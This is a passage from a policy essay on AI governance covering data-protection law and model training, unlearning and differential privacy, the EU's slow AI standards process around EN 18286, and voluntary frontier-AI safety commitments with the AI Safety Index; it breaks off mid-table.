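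China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has no general ground of legitimate interest. A company needs consent or one of several listed alternatives to process personal information, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply the same condition to training data. One alternative is using information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope. The law is stricter than the GDPR on paper, but "reasonable" could cover a great deal of scraping, depending on how regulators interpret it.

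Brazil's law closely resembles the GDPR and includes legitimate interest as a legal basis. In July 2024 the Brazilian regulator nevertheless ordered Meta to stop training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta promised to notify users and make it easier to object. The Cologne court dealt with similar training by Meta under a similar law. Meta went ahead in both places, but Brazilians got better notice only because the regulator had first stopped the training.

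### Can a developer erase someone from a model?

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave false information about noyb's founder, Maximilian Schrems. OpenAI neither corrected the error nor answered his request to know what data it was processing, according to *Generative AI and data protection*. The case shows why rights that work for databases, where a clerk can edit a person's date of birth, are hard to apply to language models, which don't store that date in any single number.

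The only sure method is to delete the data and train the model again, which can cost many millions for a frontier model. Engineers can reduce the cost by dividing the training data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate component on each, so that a deletion affects only the parts that contain the person. This works well if the person appears once. If 10 documents mention her and they are spread at random, the expected number of affected parts is

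20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8

so engineers would have to retrain two-fifths of the system for one person. Splitting the data this way also tends to make the model worse.

A cheaper method, known as approximate unlearning, trains the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted information. It can be hard to tell whether the information has been removed or the model has only stopped producing it. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. The treated models still retained 21% of the targeted information on average, and this rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models to save memory. Since companies that host models often compress them, a regulator who tested only the uncompressed version could wrongly conclude that the data had gone.

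The developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter out answers about the person. That may be enough when the model runs only on the company's own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

| Jurisdiction | Training without consent | Erasure from a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Possible on the ground of legitimate interest, after a balancing test | Depends on whether the model is anonymous |
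| United States | No general federal rule, and state laws largely exempt public information | Varies by state, with California covering AI systems that can output the data |
| China | Possible on listed grounds, including reasonable use of public information | The company must delete or, if this is technically difficult, stop all processing except storage and protection |
| Brazil | Possible on the ground of legitimate interest | People can demand deletion of excessive or unlawfully processed data, with no settled rule for models |

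China's rule could be the most demanding in the table. Read literally, it allows a developer to store, but not run, a model containing a person's data that the developer cannot remove. The Council's proposal for sensitive data is more practical because it would accept a filter. American regulators have at times gone further than either. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That is feasible for a small company's model, but few regulators would order a company to delete a model with hundreds of millions of users because it contains one person's address.

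### A definition that everyone shares

It would be easier to avoid these disputes if a model never learned much about any one person. Differential privacy gives this idea a precise meaning. Suppose a developer could train the same model twice, once with your record and once without it. Training involves chance, so each possible result has some probability. The method is differentially private if, for any set of results *S*,

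P(*S* with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(*S* without your record) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases exchanged. Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can matter, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. In practice, the developer caps how far any one example can move the model's parameters, then adds random noise to each update.

Researchers, companies and governments all use this definition, but it doesn't set a value for ε. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was in the training data and then studies the finished model, the definition (ignoring δ) limits how sure they can become.

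| ε | Largest change in probability | Observer's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

A company that sets ε, the limit on privacy loss, at 1 and a company that sets it at 8 can both truthfully advertise differential privacy. At 8, the guarantee is so loose that it rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may reveal much less than the limit allows.

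The choice of what counts as a record matters just as much. NIST's 2025 guide to these guarantees, Special Publication 800-226, advises readers to check this "unit of privacy" together with ε. For example, Google trained VaultGemma, a small language model released in September 2025, with ε at 2, counted over sequences of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If four sequences mention you, their combined guarantee weakens to ε = 4 × 2 = 8, and the factor rises from about 7 to 2,981. The guarantee therefore gives real protection to a rumour on one web page but practically none to a story on fifty. The noise also reduces the model's abilities, which Google compared to those of ordinary models about five years older.

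General privacy standards do not set such numbers. ISO/IEC 27701, which ISO and IEC revised in 2025 so that organisations can adopt it on its own, sets requirements for managing personal data, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and answering people's requests. ISO and IEC have also worked on ISO/IEC 27091, which gives guidance on privacy in AI systems. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for deletion requests, but a certificate under ISO/IEC 27701 does not establish that the company's model will not reveal phone numbers. Neither that standard nor NIST's guide sets an ε that every company must meet.

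### When privacy conflicts with fairness and safety

A company that doesn't know its users' ethnicity cannot calculate whether its system wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another. The British test that exposed bias in police face searches was possible only because the testers knew the ethnicity of the people in the photographs. Yet the GDPR gives ethnicity data some of its strictest protection. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if they cannot do so any other way. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists bias among the subjects of the omnibus proposals.

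The conflict is sharpest for small groups. If a system wrongly flags 5% of a group and the company tests 100 members, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to be much use. Reducing the margin to 1 point requires testing about 1,800 members. For a small minority, this may mean collecting sensitive data on a large share of its members, who also have the most to fear from a leak.

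Differential privacy doesn't remove the difficulty. A common method adds random noise to each published count, with a typical size of about 14 when ε is 0.1. That hardly affects a count of 500 wrongly flagged people in a large group, but it obscures a count of 5 in a small one. The company could choose a larger ε, which would add less noise but give people in the small group weaker protection. An outside tester who holds the sensitive data and gives the company only the results may be a better compromise, though someone then has to trust the tester.

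Safety and privacy also conflict over chat records. A person planning a cyberattack may split the work into many innocent-looking questions over several weeks, and a company that deletes conversations every night will not be able to connect them. OpenAI also had to analyse conversations to estimate how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and in Europe such analysis can amount to processing health data. People may tell a chatbot things they have never told anyone else because they assume the conversation is private.

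Monitoring is especially intrusive when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, of which one in a million is dangerous. A program that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will flag 990 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones. If staff review every flag, they will read roughly 1,000 innocent people's conversations for each dangerous one. A second automatic check could greatly reduce the number of harmless conversations they read, but only if its errors are largely independent of the first one's.

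Keeping records also exposes them to people outside the safety team. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The requirement to preserve new conversations ended that September. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this exposure because the developer doesn't receive the conversations, which also means the developer can't see whether someone there is misusing the model.

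Data protection law limits the purposes for which data can be used, and applying those limits to safety work could help address such conflicts. A rule could allow a company to keep flagged conversations for a fixed period, forbid it to use them for training or advertising, and require it to log who reads them. Privacy advocates and safety teams could probably agree on those terms but would find it harder to agree on the period, because 30 days may be too short to uncover an attacker who works slowly and too long to keep the conversation of someone who has just described a suicide attempt.

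## Who writes AI standards and how long it takes

Legislators often leave open details such as how long a company may keep flagged conversations, and a standards committee may end up filling them in. Several organisations run such committees for AI. Nearly all their documents are voluntary, but a company gains much more by following some than others.

| Body | Who takes part | Examples of its work | Force |
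|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | National standards bodies from around the world | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) on management systems, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) on impact assessment | Voluntary, but auditors can certify a company to 42001 |
| JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies, with business and civil society groups | EN 18286 (2026) on quality management | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard |
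| ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body | Mainly companies, also governments and universities | EN 304 223 on basic cybersecurity for AI | Voluntary |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individual engineers and companies | IEEE 7003-2024 on algorithmic bias | Voluntary |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Governments and companies | Recommendation Y.3172 (2019) on machine learning in networks | Voluntary unless a country writes it into law |
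| NIST, a US government agency | Its own staff, after public comment | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Chinese officials, companies and researchers | GB/T 45654 (2025) on generative AI services, GB 45438 (2025) on labelling AI content | The first is recommended, the second mandatory |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess its risks and keep reviewing how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance on assessing how a system may affect people, so an organisation can't be certified against it. A company can follow both and still sell a system that fails often, because neither limits the failure rate.

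TC260 has gone much further towards numerical limits. Its 2024 document on generative AI services, which preceded the national standard, requires companies to test their models with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Laboratories could use these rules to decide whether a model passes. But answers that violate "core socialist values" count as unacceptable, so another country could adopt the thresholds without using the same questions.

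NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US government formed in 2025 out of its AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models and makes voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot block a release.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

In Europe, a voluntary document can acquire legal effect. The route has seven steps, which Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, and the European Commission describe between them:

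1. The Commission consults interested groups on a draft request, and the member states approve it.
2. The standards bodies accept the request, which lists the legal requirements they should cover.
3. Experts write a draft in working groups. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote.
4. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body.
5. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
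6. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. Its checklist asks, among other things, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether different people could reproduce the tests.
7. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof. A company that uses its own methods has to convince the authorities that those methods satisfy the law. If it follows a cited standard instead, the authorities have to prove that the company falls short, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ.

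The presumption covers only the legal requirements listed in an annex to the standard. EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. A maker of recruitment software who follows the standard still needs other evidence that the software is accurate and that a person can oversee it.

The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw its citation.

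#### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

An ISO standard alone gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but decided against it, because the standard and the law define "risk" differently and set different goals for a management system.

ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, often on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, a company selling biased recruitment software might plan for lawsuits and lost customers. The Act's definition covers the harm to applicants who never get an interview. A careful company would consider both, but an auditor could certify its management system under ISO/IEC 42001 without establishing that it meets the Act's requirements.

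CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on international work where that fits the law. The Commission would still have to review and cite the adopted standard.

### The 41 months of EN 18286

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete this route for the AI Act. It sets out how a company that provides AI systems should organise, document and maintain its quality management.

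| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission issues its request | 22 May 2023 | |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 892 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 255 |
| The standard gains legal effect through the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 94 |

The first date comes from the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and the second from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The last two come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, which lists the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Some accounts instead give 19 October, when the Commission announced the citation, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

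About 72% of the 1,241 days passed before the public enquiry opened, partly because the Commission made its request a year before the AI Act became law. The committee therefore began work while legislators were still changing the text. The Commission issued an amended request in 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

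In CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the two bodies wrote that the standard "changes everything". This is generous, since the Commission had asked for standards in ten areas and EN 18286 is mainly about one of them. The Official Journal has yet to cite standards on:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through automatic logs
- transparency and information for users
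- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, meaning how to check that a system meets the requirements

These include most of what a person affected by an AI system would care about.

There is also little time left to finish the remaining standards. EN 18286 took legal effect 349 days after its enquiry began. The first high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, so at the same pace a draft would have to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be ready. Some drafts may move faster, but a separate project on robustness began only in August 2026, so that standard looks especially likely to be late. Companies also need months to put a standard into practice once the final version is available.

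### The decision to speed up

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to get the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes.

The first was to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". The second was to skip the formal vote if the enquiry produced a positive result. In that case, the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start immediately after publication.

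Some members of JTC 21 objected that this weakened consensus, which in a standards body requires an attempt to reconcile opposing arguments as well as enough votes. Their objection is strongest on the treatment of comments. Suppose 25 national bodies approve a draft, but five point out that its method for detecting bias misses small ethnic groups. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee can discuss the problem and correct the text before the final vote, whereas the faster one allows it to publish the uncorrected text and fix it later. If the Commission cites that first version, a company can obtain a presumption of conformity by using a method the committee already knows is faulty.

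CEN and CENELEC replied that they had a duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness and consensus. They said they had consulted the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. They also said that all drafts would still go through a public enquiry and that the measures were exceptional and temporary. The Commission's review offers some protection too, since the Commission can refuse to cite a faulty standard.

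The timeline of EN 18286 suggests that using a small drafting group and skipping the formal vote should be judged separately. Most of the delay came before the enquiry, and a small drafting group might shorten that stage. Skipping the formal vote saves much less time, because the vote normally lasts about eight weeks, not counting the work of resolving comments. An outsider's objection is most likely to lead to a change during that work.

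How much a mistake matters depends on the standard. If EN 18286 requires a useless document, companies waste some effort until the next version. A faulty accuracy test could let unsafe systems onto the market with legal backing, and manufacturers who had designed products around it would have a reason to oppose a better test.

### The postponement

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start dates of the high-risk duties, giving more time to the committees and the companies waiting for them.

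| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legislators gave the late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. They feared that companies would otherwise face much higher costs and that countries would interpret the rules differently.

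When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. The final law kept only those fixed dates. Companies know when they must be ready, but the duties will start on those dates even if the standards arrive early or some are still missing.

The 16-month delay also allows more products to be exempt from the high-risk duties. These duties generally don't apply to a system first placed on the market before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. One unit placed on the market before that date is enough to exempt the whole model. A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended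 for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Postponing the duties also weakens the argument for skipping the formal vote. When CEN and CENELEC adopted their measures, the first duties were due to apply in August 2026, before even the accelerated standards would be ready. There is now time to address comments and hold a formal vote on a draft whose enquiry ends by early 2027, though there may not be for one that enters enquiry later.

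The missing standards could increase some manufacturers' expenses as well as their uncertainty. Certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, the company keeps this option for a high-risk AI product only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all the AI Act's main technical requirements. If standards for even one requirement, such as robustness, were missing, the company could have to pay for an outside assessment.

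The committees also have more work now. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

Besides the delays, the Omnibus added the ban on "nudification" tools and a similar one on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. It also lets companies outside the high-risk category, and organisations that use AI systems, process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Finally, it replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures that support such understanding.

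### Who sits on the committees

A standard on human oversight or bias involves choices that engineers cannot make from technical knowledge alone. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the two private bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), calling on the EU to forbid the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

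The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates these committees. Of the 143 members of JTC 21, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to the group's figures as summarised in *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

The Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent the experts in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

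These claims differ less than they seem to. Fifty-five per cent of 143 is about 79 people. If eight of them were self-employed consultants who described themselves as independent, the corporate group would shrink to 71, just under half. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission says it has no official statistics.

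The number of participants is also a poor measure of influence. A company may send someone who works on a draft every week, while a university researcher attends when teaching allows. But large technology companies did not write EN 18286 alone. Small Business Standards, an association for small businesses, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups. It contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

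The Commission defends a central role for industry on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. Both are good reasons to include companies, but they don't justify leaving other groups with too little money to take part.

#### The cost of taking part

An expert who spent one day a week on EN 18286 for all 41 months would work on it for about 178 days. At 600 euros a day, that would cost roughly 107,000 euros, excluding travel. A large software company can treat this as part of an employee's job, but it would be a serious expense for a disability charity, which may care about only one paragraph on speech recognition.

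Public money covers part of the gap. The Commission gives the four officially recognised groups these average amounts a year:

| Group | Whom it represents | Average annual EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

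This money pays for their work on all standards, from toys to electrical equipment, not only AI. ECOS seems to follow the AI work without taking much part in technical discussions. A separate programme, StandICT.eu, has given more than 7 million euros to over 900 European experts in information technology standards. The average is a little under 8,000 euros each, enough to pay for about 13 days of the hypothetical expert's time.

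The Commission acknowledges that the recognised groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, wants participation to be free of charge. It also supports stronger voting rights and a guaranteed minimum level of participation for affected groups. Stronger voting rights would matter most at the formal vote, which the faster procedure can skip.

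### The Ombudsman's case

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. These demands resembled the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the Commission had to disclose harmonised standards it had wanted to withhold, because of the public interest in free access to the law.

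In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely, and noted that seven of its officials were registered as observers. But it argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It said publishing preparatory texts would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. It also argued that if it applied its expert group rules on conflicts of interest, the committee would lose the AI companies whose expertise it needs.

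That last point is a fair objection to excluding people with a conflict of interest, but a poor one to naming their employers, which would exclude nobody. The argument about legal effect is correct but not very reassuring, because by the time a standard becomes part of the law, the committee has already made the choices an outsider might want to question.

The Commission attached a separate reply from CEN and CENELEC. Under their rules, working documents should not circulate outside the bodies involved, but every draft goes through an enquiry open to all interested parties. They said they had made "significant efforts" for AI, beyond what was customary, and listed a public website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, 2025) is meant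 to help more people take part.

From these measures, outsiders can learn what the committee is working on, but not who asked for a requirement or who argued against it. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who said what in unofficial discussions. Such rules can help people compromise, because an expert may drop a demand more easily if their employer's competitors won't hear about it. Publishing affiliations and minutes of decisions would leave most of that protection in place.

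Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public should have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She arranged for her staff to ask Commission officials whether they had legal means to require more openness.

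The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which her office published on 27 November, nevertheless announced a request for change. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She cannot compel the Commission to follow them.

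The outcome undermines the claim that nobody supervises the committees, but it does not answer BEUC's deeper concern. The Commission says it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. Where the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, several quite different limits might fit, and the committee would still choose between them.

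### Faster routes

Other documents can guide companies sooner, though usually with less legal force.

| Route | Who writes it | Time | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | A standards committee | 41 months for EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and other groups | About nine months for the 2025 code on general-purpose AI | Can help show compliance, but gives no presumption |
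| Common specification | The Commission | No fixed schedule | Presumption of conformity |
| Commission guidance | The Commission | No fixed schedule | Explains the law but gives no presumption |
| Early draft for comment | A standards body or government agency | Often months | None |

A code of practice can be finished quickly because national bodies do not have to approve it. Its legal effect is weaker partly because a court or regulator has less reason to defer to a text that went through fewer checks. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited. Developers of general-purpose models can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company can leave a code if it dislikes the final version, but a manufacturer that needs a presumption of conformity has few alternatives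 to a harmonised standard.

The AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would by following a harmonised standard. Elected governments and the Parliament can hold the Commission to account more easily than they can a private committee, which is an advantage when the text contains choices about rights. But the Commission has less experience of how companies build products. In February 2026 it had no plans to use this power, preferring to fill gaps with guidance and reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

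In 2025 NIST started a pilot project that changes the beginning of the process. Its staff collect suggestions from the public and then write a rough text, called a "zero draft". People can comment on the draft before NIST passes it to a private standards body, which puts it through its usual procedure. The first topics included how to document datasets and models, and how to test AI systems.

An early draft lets people without a travel budget criticise a text before committee members have spent two years defending it. It might also have exposed some of the problems the Commission found in the European drafts in February 2025. But whoever writes the first version has a large influence on the last one, because a committee under pressure tends to edit the text it already has. An agency can reduce that influence by publishing rival versions of the disputed clauses, with the reasons for each.

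The committee could publish drafts of the standards still missing in Europe before the formal enquiry and still hold a final vote. It could limit the enquiry to the points that remain in dispute, then vote after answering the comments. This would take more of its experts' time at the start, which is hardest for the consumer groups and charities with the least time to spare.

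## Whether companies keep the commitments they share

While European committees work on the missing standards, most of the detailed rules for frontier models are ones developers have promised to follow. Companies have made several joint promises since 2024, but outsiders can check only a few.

### What companies have promised

| Commitment | Who agreed | Most demanding part | What an outsider can check |
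|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu | No development or release of a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own thresholds | Whether the company has published a safety framework |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Safety teams, and tests before release | Little, unless the company publishes its tests |
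| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | Limits on risk that the company sets in advance, and reports to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office can demand evidence, but the public sees much less |
| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI | An outside audit of safety controls | Whether the company has hired an auditor |
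| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No formal signatories | Humans always in control of AI | Nothing specific |

The Seoul text has the strongest wording. In AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and its approach "may evolve" as long as it explains the change publicly. The UK government had added more organisations to the list of signatories by February 2025.

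The Chinese commitments, which an industry alliance organised, cover similar topics, including data security, transparency and testing a model's safeguards by trying to break them. They include nothing equivalent to the Seoul promise to stop.

The EU code differs from the others because it helps companies comply with a law. Under its safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, developers must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, send the AI Office a report on each model, and notify it of serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both still have to meet the Act's requirements, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't.

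The White House accord has no such law behind it. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Each company promises internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies had already done or promised some of this.

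The accord now has deadlines. The companies agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if no one had examined a model yet.

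In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. The audits could be useful to both sides, because a later law could require the ones that worked. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

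The Dumfries House Principles are the least specific of the five. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III called in September and the confidential discussions that followed. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes the demand that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Some news reports, including LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others as signatories. But *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), from the charity that published the text, names them only as participants and says the aim is not to prescribe regulation. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, likewise found no list of signatories. Because the companies may not have signed the principles, it would be hard to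 accuse any of them of breaking a commitment.

Companies have been slow to keep even specific promises. At the 2023 summit in Britain, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. About six months later, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

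### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July, is the most systematic attempt to check what companies do. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

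| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
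| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The index found that one signatory, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework nearly sixteen months after that deadline. It also called on Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. These are the clearest failures to keep a shared commitment, because anyone can check whether a framework has been published.

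Small changes in the grades mean much less. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28; a 2.30 would have kept it at C+. If all seven experts graded all six areas and each area counts equally, the score is an average of 42 grades. Raising three of them by one step (from C to C+, for example) would add about 0.02, enough to restore the C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

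The institute also campaigns for stricter rules. Two of the index's indicators are whether a company has endorsed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute published, and whether it answered the institute's survey. If all ten indicators in the information-sharing area counted equally, these two would together add at most about 0.14 points to the overall score. That could move a company across a grade boundary, but it is too little to explain why Anthropic scored 2.33 points more than Mistral. The larger problem is that the experts can grade only what they see, so a secretive company may get a worse grade than its practices deserve.

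Google DeepMind raised a similar objection to the July 2025 edition, saying its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. This may be true, but only the company can provide the evidence.

Some commitments are hard for even the company to check. The experts criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to an American strike that killed many civilians. Asked about the company's possible role in such a strike, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Neither he nor an auditor can confirm that without the customer's records.

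### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

The three highest-rated developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds. The table compares what they promise to do when a model reaches a threshold, using OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Company | What follows when a model reaches a threshold | Who decides | What if competitors are less careful? |
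|---|---|---|---|
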